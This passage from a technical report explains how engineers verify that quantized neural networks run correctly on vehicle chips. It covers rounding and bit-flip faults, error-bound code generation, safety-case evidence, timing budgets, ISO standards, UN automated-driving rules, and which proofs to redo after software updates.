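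Floating-point rounding also makes verification harder because it can break properties that are obvious in exact arithmetic. The activation function x / (1 + |x|) should never decrease as x rises. In 32-bit floating point, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999.

All 912 programs use floating point, so the results don't transfer directly to an 8-bit network. Integer code can avoid the math library by using lookup tables, and its sums don't depend on the order of addition. But the size of the code would still be a problem, as it was for the exact solvers described earlier.

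Verifying one routine at a time is more realistic. ESBMC gave correct verdicts for 72 of the 86 single-layer programs and no wrong verdicts for the rest. Engineers could use such a tool to prove that the requantization routine matches the verifier's formula for every possible accumulator value.

Engineers should first run the exact version of the verification tool they plan to use on programs with known verdicts. An earlier version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts on the benchmark because of a programming error that its developers hadn't noticed. Newer versions can also give fewer correct verdicts, as the 2026 version did with 114 correct and none wrong, compared with 231 correct and ten wrong for the 2025 version.

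A proof about source code does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly or that the processor executes it correctly. Engineers may not even have the source code for the kernels that run on a vehicle's accelerator.

### Generating code with a proved error bound

*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method for generating code that uses only integers. The user sets the largest acceptable difference between the outputs of the floating-point network and the generated code, and the method uses linear programming to choose a number format for each neuron that keeps the difference within that limit.

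The example neuron shows the kind of calculation involved. Its real weights are 0.24 and −0.14, and suppose its output may be wrong by at most 0.01. With six fractional bits, rounding to the nearest value changes a number by at most 1/128, or about 0.0078. If both inputs and the output use this format, and the weights are exact, the error is at most

0.24 × 0.0078 + 0.14 × 0.0078 + 0.0078 ≈ 0.0108

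This is slightly too much. Adding one fractional bit only to the output halves the last term and reduces the limit to about 0.0069. In a complete network, each neuron's error affects the next layer, so the generator has to set all the formats together.

*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar et al., 2023) also combines different number lengths with a proved error bound. Kushner and colleagues describe such methods as choosing a number of bits for each layer, and note that the bounds hold only under fixed assumptions about the network and its operating conditions. An input outside the assumed range could make the bound invalid, as it could with Popinns.

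If the bound is sound, engineers can use it as δ in the margin rule. However, it doesn't cover errors in the generator, the compiler or the chip. This approach also suits ordinary processors better than a vehicle's accelerator, which supports only a few number formats. If a layer needs 11 bits, an accelerator limited to INT8 and INT16 would have to use 16.

### Faults in the stored weights

All the checks so far depend on the chip reading the same weights that the engineers verified. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in memory and change a weight. Chips usually store signed integers in two's complement, a format in which the highest bit of an 8-bit number counts as −128. Flipping that bit changes a weight of 85 to −43, while flipping the lowest bit changes it only to 84.

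In the example neuron, with inputs of 31 and 18, a single flip in the weight of 12 can have very different effects:

| Weight after the flip | Accumulator | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 (no flip) | 246 | 2 |
| 13 (lowest bit) | 277 | 3 |
| 76 (second-highest bit) | 2,230 | 22 |
| −116 (highest bit) | −3,722 | 0 |

A single bit flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, a flip in the exponent can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7 × 10^37. Quantization therefore limits the damage from a flip, but it doesn't make a network safe.

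*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* presents BFAVerifier, which can prove that a network tolerates such changes. By default, the guarantee covers a change to any one weight or bias, with at most n flipped bits:

for every input x in the region, every parameter w, and every w′ that differs from w in at most n bits: F(x) is still the correct label after w′ replaces w

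Checking every altered network separately takes too long. The largest network in the experiments has about 6.1 million parameters, so at 8 bits each there are about 48 million ways to flip a single bit. If up to four bits of one parameter can flip, each parameter has 162 possible changes instead of eight.

BFAVerifier replaces a parameter with ranges that contain all its possible altered values. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight of 12 can change it to 4, 8, 13, 14, 28, 44, 76 or −116. The tool handles positive and negative values separately, so it would analyse the range from 4 to 76 and the single value −116. It uses bound propagation to check whether the correct class still has the highest score. If the bounds are too wide to tell, it halves the range and tries again. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver then checks any parameters that remain undecided.

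The experiments used handwritten-digit classifiers and ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and parameters of 4 to 8 bits. Bound propagation with these ranges was up to 30 times faster than checking each alteration separately and proved a similar number of cases. The MILP solver settled many of the remaining cases. The researchers report that the tool could verify most of the benchmark networks. For ACAS Xu, however, they used retrained networks because standard bound propagation could prove few properties of the original ones.

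When BFAVerifier can't complete a proof, it lists the parameters it couldn't show to be safe. A manufacturer could give these extra protection, such as spare copies, instead of protecting every weight.

BFAVerifier's guarantee assumes that the chip converts the stored integers back to real numbers and calculates in floating point, so it doesn't cover the rounding and clipping of activations in an INT8 network. It also doesn't cover faults in activations, accumulators or the circuits that do the arithmetic. By default, it doesn't cover flips in two different weights either, so a second flip could make the proof invalid if the vehicle hasn't detected and repaired the first.

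### Arithmetic that adapts its precision

Kushner and colleagues propose changing the arithmetic so that a proof about the original network applies more directly to the chip. Their method calculates the most significant digits of each number first and the rest only as needed. For example, when a ReLU neuron's sum is negative, the calculation can stop once the sign is certain.

They measured how many 8-bit floating-point blocks the comparisons in one example network needed:

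| Layers | Comparisons | Average number of blocks | Largest number of blocks | Needed more than one block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution with ReLU | 5,290,000 | 1.004 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Max pooling | 3,630,000 | 1.229 | 1,151 | 18.3% |
| Whole network | 8,920,000 | 1.095 | 1,151 | 7.7% |

Max pooling keeps the largest of several values. The calculations took longest when two values were exactly equal, because extra detail never showed a difference. The layer can keep either of two equal values, but the chip can't distinguish an exact tie from a very close result without calculating further. A vehicle would need a limit on this extra work and a sound rule for what to do when the chip reaches it.

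The software version works but adds significant overhead, so the researchers are designing a systolic array, a grid of simple processing units that pass results to their neighbours. They plan to keep three copies of the most significant parts of each number to protect them against bit flips. They hadn't finished the hardware when they published the paper, which gives no figures for speed or energy. For now, engineers have to verify the integer arithmetic of the chips they can buy.

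### A checklist for one layer

The example neuron, which takes 8-bit inputs from 0 to 255, can represent one output of a layer. The following steps connect the verifier's formula to the chip's output.

1. **Write out the formula.** The verifier uses y = clip(round(0.01 × (12·x1 − 7·x2))), with clipping limits of 0 and 255.

2. **Replace the scale with the compiler's constants.** In the earlier example, these were a multiplier of 1,374,389,535 and a shift of 37 bits. Engineers should read the constants and integer weights from the compiled network, since the training software may hold different ones.

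3. **Rule out overflow.** The accumulator always lies between −1,785 and 3,060, so it fits easily in 32 bits. But multiplying 3,060 by the multiplier gives about 4.2 trillion, so the chip needs a wider register for this product.

4. **Check requantization for every accumulator value.** There are only 4,846 whole numbers in this range, so engineers can run the routine on all of them and compare the results with the formula. A neuron with 784 inputs has at most about 51 million possible values under LiteRT's limits, which is still practical.

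5. **Choose inputs that expose particular faults.** The table gives the correct outputs and those that three faults would produce. The 8-bit multiplier is 164 with a shift of 14, and the last column assumes that the chip keeps only the lowest eight bits of a negative result.

| Inputs | Accumulator | Correct output | Chip drops the fraction | Chip uses an 8-bit multiplier | Chip ignores the lower limit |
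| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31, 18 | 246 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29, 14 | 250 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 248, 4 | 2,948 | 29 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| 0, 255 | −1,785 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 238 |

The inputs 31 and 18, used throughout the earlier examples, don't reveal any of these faults.

6. **Check that every weight has an effect.** Raising only the second input leaves the output at 0, so it can't show whether the chip uses the weight of −7. With the first input at 255, raising the second from 0 to 255 should lower the output from 31 to 13.

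7. **Run the tests on the vehicle's chip.** Engineers should use the real layer size and the production kernels, and compare the layer's outputs before later layers can hide a difference. They then repeat the process for the other neurons, which may have different weights and scales.

8. **Record what was tested and check it in the vehicle.** The record should identify the compiled file, the kernel version and the chip. Yadav converted the same weights 13 times and got 13 files with different checksums, so engineers have to test the exact file they will install. The vehicle can then compare the stored weights with that file's checksum at startup and while driving, to detect bits that have flipped since the test.

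## Using the results in a vehicle release: time limits, updates and safety standards

The checks above can show that a chip computes the verified network. Before releasing the software, a manufacturer also needs to know that the proof covers a real danger, that the chip produces its output in time and that the vehicle stays safe when the network is wrong. Engineers usually set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. The table outlines one for a network that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians.

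| Claim | Evidence | How the claim can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specification describes a driving hazard | Hazard analysis, review by driving experts | The proof covers tiny pixel changes, but the danger is a pedestrian in the dark |
| The quantized network satisfies the specification | A direct proof, or a margin proof with a bound on the quantization error | The solver runs out of time |
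| The compiled network matches the quantized network | Bit-by-bit comparison, code verification | The compiler merges two layers and removes a rounding step |
| The chip delivers each output in time | Timing measurements under full load | Another program slows down memory access |
| The vehicle stays safe when the network errs | Tests of monitors, other sensors and fallback functions | The backup sensor fails in the same fog |

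A solver's result supports only the claim about the quantized network. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), a convincing safety case for machine learning also requires checking data quality and measuring performance in varied conditions.

### Turning driving hazards into specifications

Pixel perturbations are easy to formalize but cover little of what endangers a car. The largest perturbation radius in EQV's robustness tests was 16 brightness levels. If the image shifts by one pixel, a dark pixel at the edge of a traffic sign can change from 40 to 220, a difference of 180 levels. A 10% increase in exposure also falls outside the tested radius, because it raises a pixel of 200 to 220.

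Engineers can specify a change of exposure directly by making all the pixels vary together. For an image x*, the input condition could be

x_i = c · x*_i + d for every pixel i, with 0.9 ≤ c ≤ 1.1 and −10 ≤ d ≤ 10

This condition is linear and has two unknowns in total, rather than one per pixel. An integer-programming solver can use it, with the rounding of each pixel encoded like the rounding of a neuron. Plain interval bounds would lose most of the benefit because they treat the pixels as independent. But there is no comparable formula for most hazards that a camera network faces, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van.

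Specifications are easier to write for a controller whose inputs are distances and speeds. Bachiri turns written requirements into formal properties for the HIGHWAY-ENV traffic simulator. One requirement says that the car must slow down smoothly in the third (left) lane when one vehicle is at least 20 metres ahead and another is at least 7 metres to the right. The relative speeds of the surrounding vehicles must also have stayed between −2.5 and 1.5 metres per second for at least five time steps. For a single moment, this could become

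lane = 3, d_front ≥ 20, d_right ≥ 7 and −2.5 ≤ v_i ≤ 1.5 for every surrounding vehicle i together imply action = "slower"

This formula leaves out the five time steps. The simplification is sound because a network that satisfies the formula at every moment also satisfies the written requirement on when to slow down, but the formula is stricter than the requirement. It also leaves out the word "smoothly", because choosing the action "slower" doesn't determine how hard the car brakes. Somebody has to check the braking separately.

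Writing the formula also exposes a problem in the requirement, which sets no upper limit on the distance ahead. Read literally, it makes the car slow down for a vehicle 200 metres away. A solver could prove that a network obeys this rule even though few drivers would want it to. People who understand driving therefore need to review the formula as well as the original text.

For emergency braking, physics can supply the specification. A car travelling at speed v, with a response time t and a braking deceleration b, needs a distance of

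v·t + v² / (2b)

to stop. At 100 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, this is 69 metres. The specification could require the output "brake" whenever a stationary obstacle in the car's path is closer than that. If the system actually takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the car needs 77 metres, and a network that satisfies the specification can still brake too late.

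### Time and memory budgets

The optimized version of Alpamayo 1.5 took 944 milliseconds to plan one path on a Jetson Thor. A car at 100 km/h travels 26 metres in that time, so engineers have a strong reason to use fewer bits.

Memory capacity and memory speed each limit the number of bits per weight. Suppose a network has N weights, the chip has M bytes of memory for them, and it must read them all within T seconds at a rate of B bytes a second. Then

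bits per weight ≤ the smaller of 8M/N and 8BT/N

Suppose a network has 10 billion weights, 12 gigabytes of available memory and a limit of 30 milliseconds for reading the weights. The memory can hold up to 9.6 bits per weight, but at the 273 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA gives for Thor, only 6.6 bits per weight can be read in time. An 8-bit version would therefore fit in memory but take too long to read, at 37 milliseconds. The next shorter weight format documented for Thor is 4-bit, which would take 18 milliseconds. This calculation leaves out activations, scales and other programs that use the same memory, all of which tighten the limits.

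A safety property may need more precision than the budgets allow. In Bachiri's calculations for ACAS Xu, one property needed 20 fractional bits of accuracy. If the budgets allow only 8 bits, engineers can still try to verify the 8-bit network directly, since its errors may not affect that property. If they find a counterexample, running the solver longer won't remove it, so they need to retrain the network, make it smaller, choose a faster chip or reconsider the property.

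Published speeds are usually averages, while a braking function depends on its slowest responses. Suppose a network normally takes 20 milliseconds per frame but takes 60 milliseconds once in 10,000 frames. If the camera records 30 frames a second and each must be processed within 33 milliseconds, the network misses its deadline about 11 times an hour. Many networks perform the same operations on every input, so most of this variation comes from other programs using the same memory and processors. Engineers should therefore measure processing times with all of the vehicle's software running.

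Some designs also have running times that depend on the input. Alpamayo takes longer when it generates more reasoning, and the adaptive arithmetic that Kushner and colleagues propose takes much longer on some inputs than on others. With either design, the manufacturer needs to set a time limit and a safe action for the vehicle to take when the network exceeds it.

### What the safety standards require

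Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of the safety case. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a software bug or a failed memory cell. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as designed but whose specification or performance isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both for AI.

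| Subject | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | Excludes normal performance | Weak specifications and weak performance | Safety requirements, data, testing and safety analysis |
| Conversion for the chip | Confidence in software tools, change management | Any loss of performance that results | Confidence in AI frameworks and tools |
| Target hardware | Evaluation of hardware, random faults | Leaves faults to ISO 26262 | Random hardware errors in AI elements, integration of the AI system |
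| Status in December 2026 | 2018 edition published, new edition of Part 8 in ballot | 2022 edition published, second edition registered as a project | 2024 edition published, due for revision |

If a quantized network misses cyclists because its quantization scales are too coarse, the accuracy loss fits ISO 21448's definition of a performance insufficiency and isn't a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a robustness proof supports an argument under that standard only if the perturbations represent natural effects such as sensor noise.

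Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers the processes that matter most for conversion. The draft of its new edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, which should end in early January 2027. The draft exempts systems already in production or development when the new edition comes out, but addresses later changes to them. A second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage, according to ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*.

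Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer has to justify its confidence in each software tool. As *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains, engineers assess whether a fault in the tool could affect safety and how likely they are to detect the resulting error. These two assessments determine the tool confidence level, which determines how much evidence the tool needs. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) warns that several machine-learning tools may be rated level 2 or 3, the levels that call for qualification, because other steps are unlikely to catch their errors.

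A false "safe" verdict from a neural network verifier is harder to catch than a false counterexample. Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a "safe" verdict gives them no input to run. A second, independently written verifier would make false "safe" verdicts easier to detect. Engineers can also test the verifier on problems with known answers, as the 2021 paper did for its own tool. Bit-by-bit comparison gives them a way to catch conversion errors made by the chip maker's compiler.

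ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the trained model itself. It has clauses on integrating and testing the AI system, confidence in development tools, and retraining and reapproving a model after release. But neither its scope nor its table of contents mentions quantization, and ISO states that the standard doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much for detailed requirements, so each manufacturer has to build a safety argument for its own project.

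A safety argument has to start from measurable targets. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements, including the system's safety requirements, the definition of its inputs and weaknesses found during operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the specification assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. A verifier may therefore prove that a network is robust within a perturbation radius of 4 without anybody knowing whether that radius is large enough.

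### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving, which aren't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object by 30 January 2027. CTV News reports that the treaty has 62 parties, so 13 objections would block the regulation. Countries that apply it will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate treaty without mutual recognition.

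UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring of vehicles on the road. They must also show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, using simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Formal proof isn't among the listed methods, but a manufacturer can include one in the safety case, which is central to the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records that a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a UN meeting in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

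Governments are discussing changes that would affect verification. Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from perception to driving decisions, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a model failed. The Netherlands has suggested regulating how companies develop and change their AI, which would avoid a new approval for every model update. The United Kingdom is considering approving the driving system and the vehicle separately. GlobalAutoRegs, which collects these proposals, notes that suppliers might then withhold information from vehicle manufacturers. This information could include the multipliers, shifts and merged layers that a verifier's proof has to match.

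### Which evidence to redo after an update

Retraining changes the weights, while recalibration keeps the original weights but changes the scales and zero points. A new compiler version can change the executable even if the weights, scales and zero points stay the same. According to the copy on Glama, UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates, counts a change of configuration parameters as part of an update. New scales probably count as such a change. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard for the update process.

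| Evidence | New weights | Recalibration | New compiler version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis and specification | Review if the network's task or inputs change | Keep | Keep |
| Margin proof for the original network | Redo | Keep | Keep |
| Proof for the quantized network, or bound on its error | Redo | Redo | Keep only if the integer arithmetic is the same |
| Accuracy by object class and weather | Redo | Redo | Keep only if the outputs are the same |
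| Comparison of the chip with the model | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Running time and memory use | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Confidence in the compiler | Keep | Keep | Redo |
| Tests of monitors and fallback functions | Redo where they depend on the network | Redo where they depend on the network | Keep only if outputs and timing are the same |
| Record of the file, kernels and checksum | Replace | Replace | Replace |

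The example neuron shows why recalibration requires a new proof even when the weights stay the same. Its specification required an output of at most 0.26 when the first input is 31 or 32 and the second is 18. With an output scale of 0.1, the neuron violated this because its output reached 0.3. If recalibration changes the scale to 0.08, the accumulator values of 246 and 258 rescale to 3.08 and 3.23. Both round to 3, which now represents 0.24, so the neuron satisfies the specification. With a scale of 0.09, both accumulator values again become 3, but this represents 0.27, so the neuron violates the specification for both inputs.

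After a compiler update, engineers can first compare the integer weights, multipliers, shifts, rounding rules and merged layers with those in the previous version. If they all match, the proof about the quantized network still applies to the intended arithmetic. The chip comparison remains necessary because the new version may use different kernels that could be faulty. Matching outputs on sample images alone wouldn't justify keeping the old proof, because the two versions could differ on other inputs.

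A fleet with several chip versions multiplies this work. With three versions and monthly updates, a manufacturer produces 36 compiled networks a year. If the chips all use the same integer arithmetic, one proof about the quantized network can cover all three. Otherwise, engineers need up to three proofs a month, although the same margin proof for the original network can still be used for every chip.

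The time available between updates also limits what engineers can prove. The hard cases in EQEV's experiments took about 344 CPU-hours for each decided image. At that rate, 500 images would occupy the same 336-processor cluster for 21 days, leaving little time to fix anything before the next monthly release. Checking three quantized versions would take 64 days. A manufacturer could limit these proofs to a small, fixed set of important cases. It could also test each new network on counterexamples from earlier versions, which takes almost no time.

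When the software is divided into modules, an update invalidates less evidence. If only the controller changes, the proofs and accuracy measurements for the perception network remain valid, though the manufacturer still has to test the two together. Retraining an end-to-end model, by contrast, can change every part of the system's behaviour.

### Where formal verification is worth its cost

Verification is most worthwhile for small functions with few inputs. A braking monitor that receives the speed in whole kilometres per hour, from 0 to 150, and the distance in steps of 10 centimetres, up to 200 metres, has 302,151 possible inputs, so engineers can run them all. At a million runs a second, testing every combination of five 8-bit inputs would take about 13 days, and six inputs would take almost nine years. A solver becomes useful at about this number of inputs, while the network can still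 be small enough for the solver to finish. Bachiri's proofs for the HIGHWAY-ENV controller took at most 18 minutes, so engineers could repeat them overnight after every update.

Cars also contain small AI functions outside the driving system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. It first separates the AI model from the surrounding conventional software and determines which standard applies to each part. The study leaves out ISO 21448 because the function doesn't depend on complex sensors. The model's inputs are much easier to describe than a street scene, so functions of this kind are good candidates for proofs.

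For a large perception network, road testing has an advantage over proofs because it exercises the whole safety case at once. The camera records real fog, the production chip runs the compiled network under its normal load, and the vehicle has to cope with the network's mistakes. A proof about pixel perturbations covers none of this, and verifiers can't handle exact integer models of networks this large.

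Road testing is slow when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one serious failure per 10 million kilometres, a manufacturer needs about 30 million kilometres without one. Two hundred test cars that each drive 500 kilometres a day would take 300 days. With monthly updates, the network would change about ten times before the test ended. Simulation and recorded drives are faster, but a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had made a different decision.

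Redundancy can lower the risk without a proof if the backup fails in different situations. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases. If a fifth of each detector's misses happen in conditions in which both fail, the joint rate is at least 0.2%, which is 20 times as high. Two quantized versions of the same network would be poor backups for each other because they share their training data and most of their weaknesses. A camera and a radar are more likely to fail at different times.

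When a network is too large to verify, engineers can still use formal methods to monitor the system at runtime. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes monitors that check the system against formal specifications while it runs, and presents them as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. Engineers can use the recorded violations to improve the model or the specification. For example, a monitor might make the car slow down if a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output in the middle of an empty road. It wouldn't react to a pedestrian the detector never found unless it could compare the detector's output with data from another sensor.

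A manufacturer with a limited budget should therefore verify the monitor, the braking rule and the fallback controller exactly, and repeat those proofs with every release. For the perception network, money is better spent on varied test data, independent sensors and measurements on the production chip. Verification tools can still find counterexamples for that network even when a full proof is infeasible, and engineers can add them to the test set.
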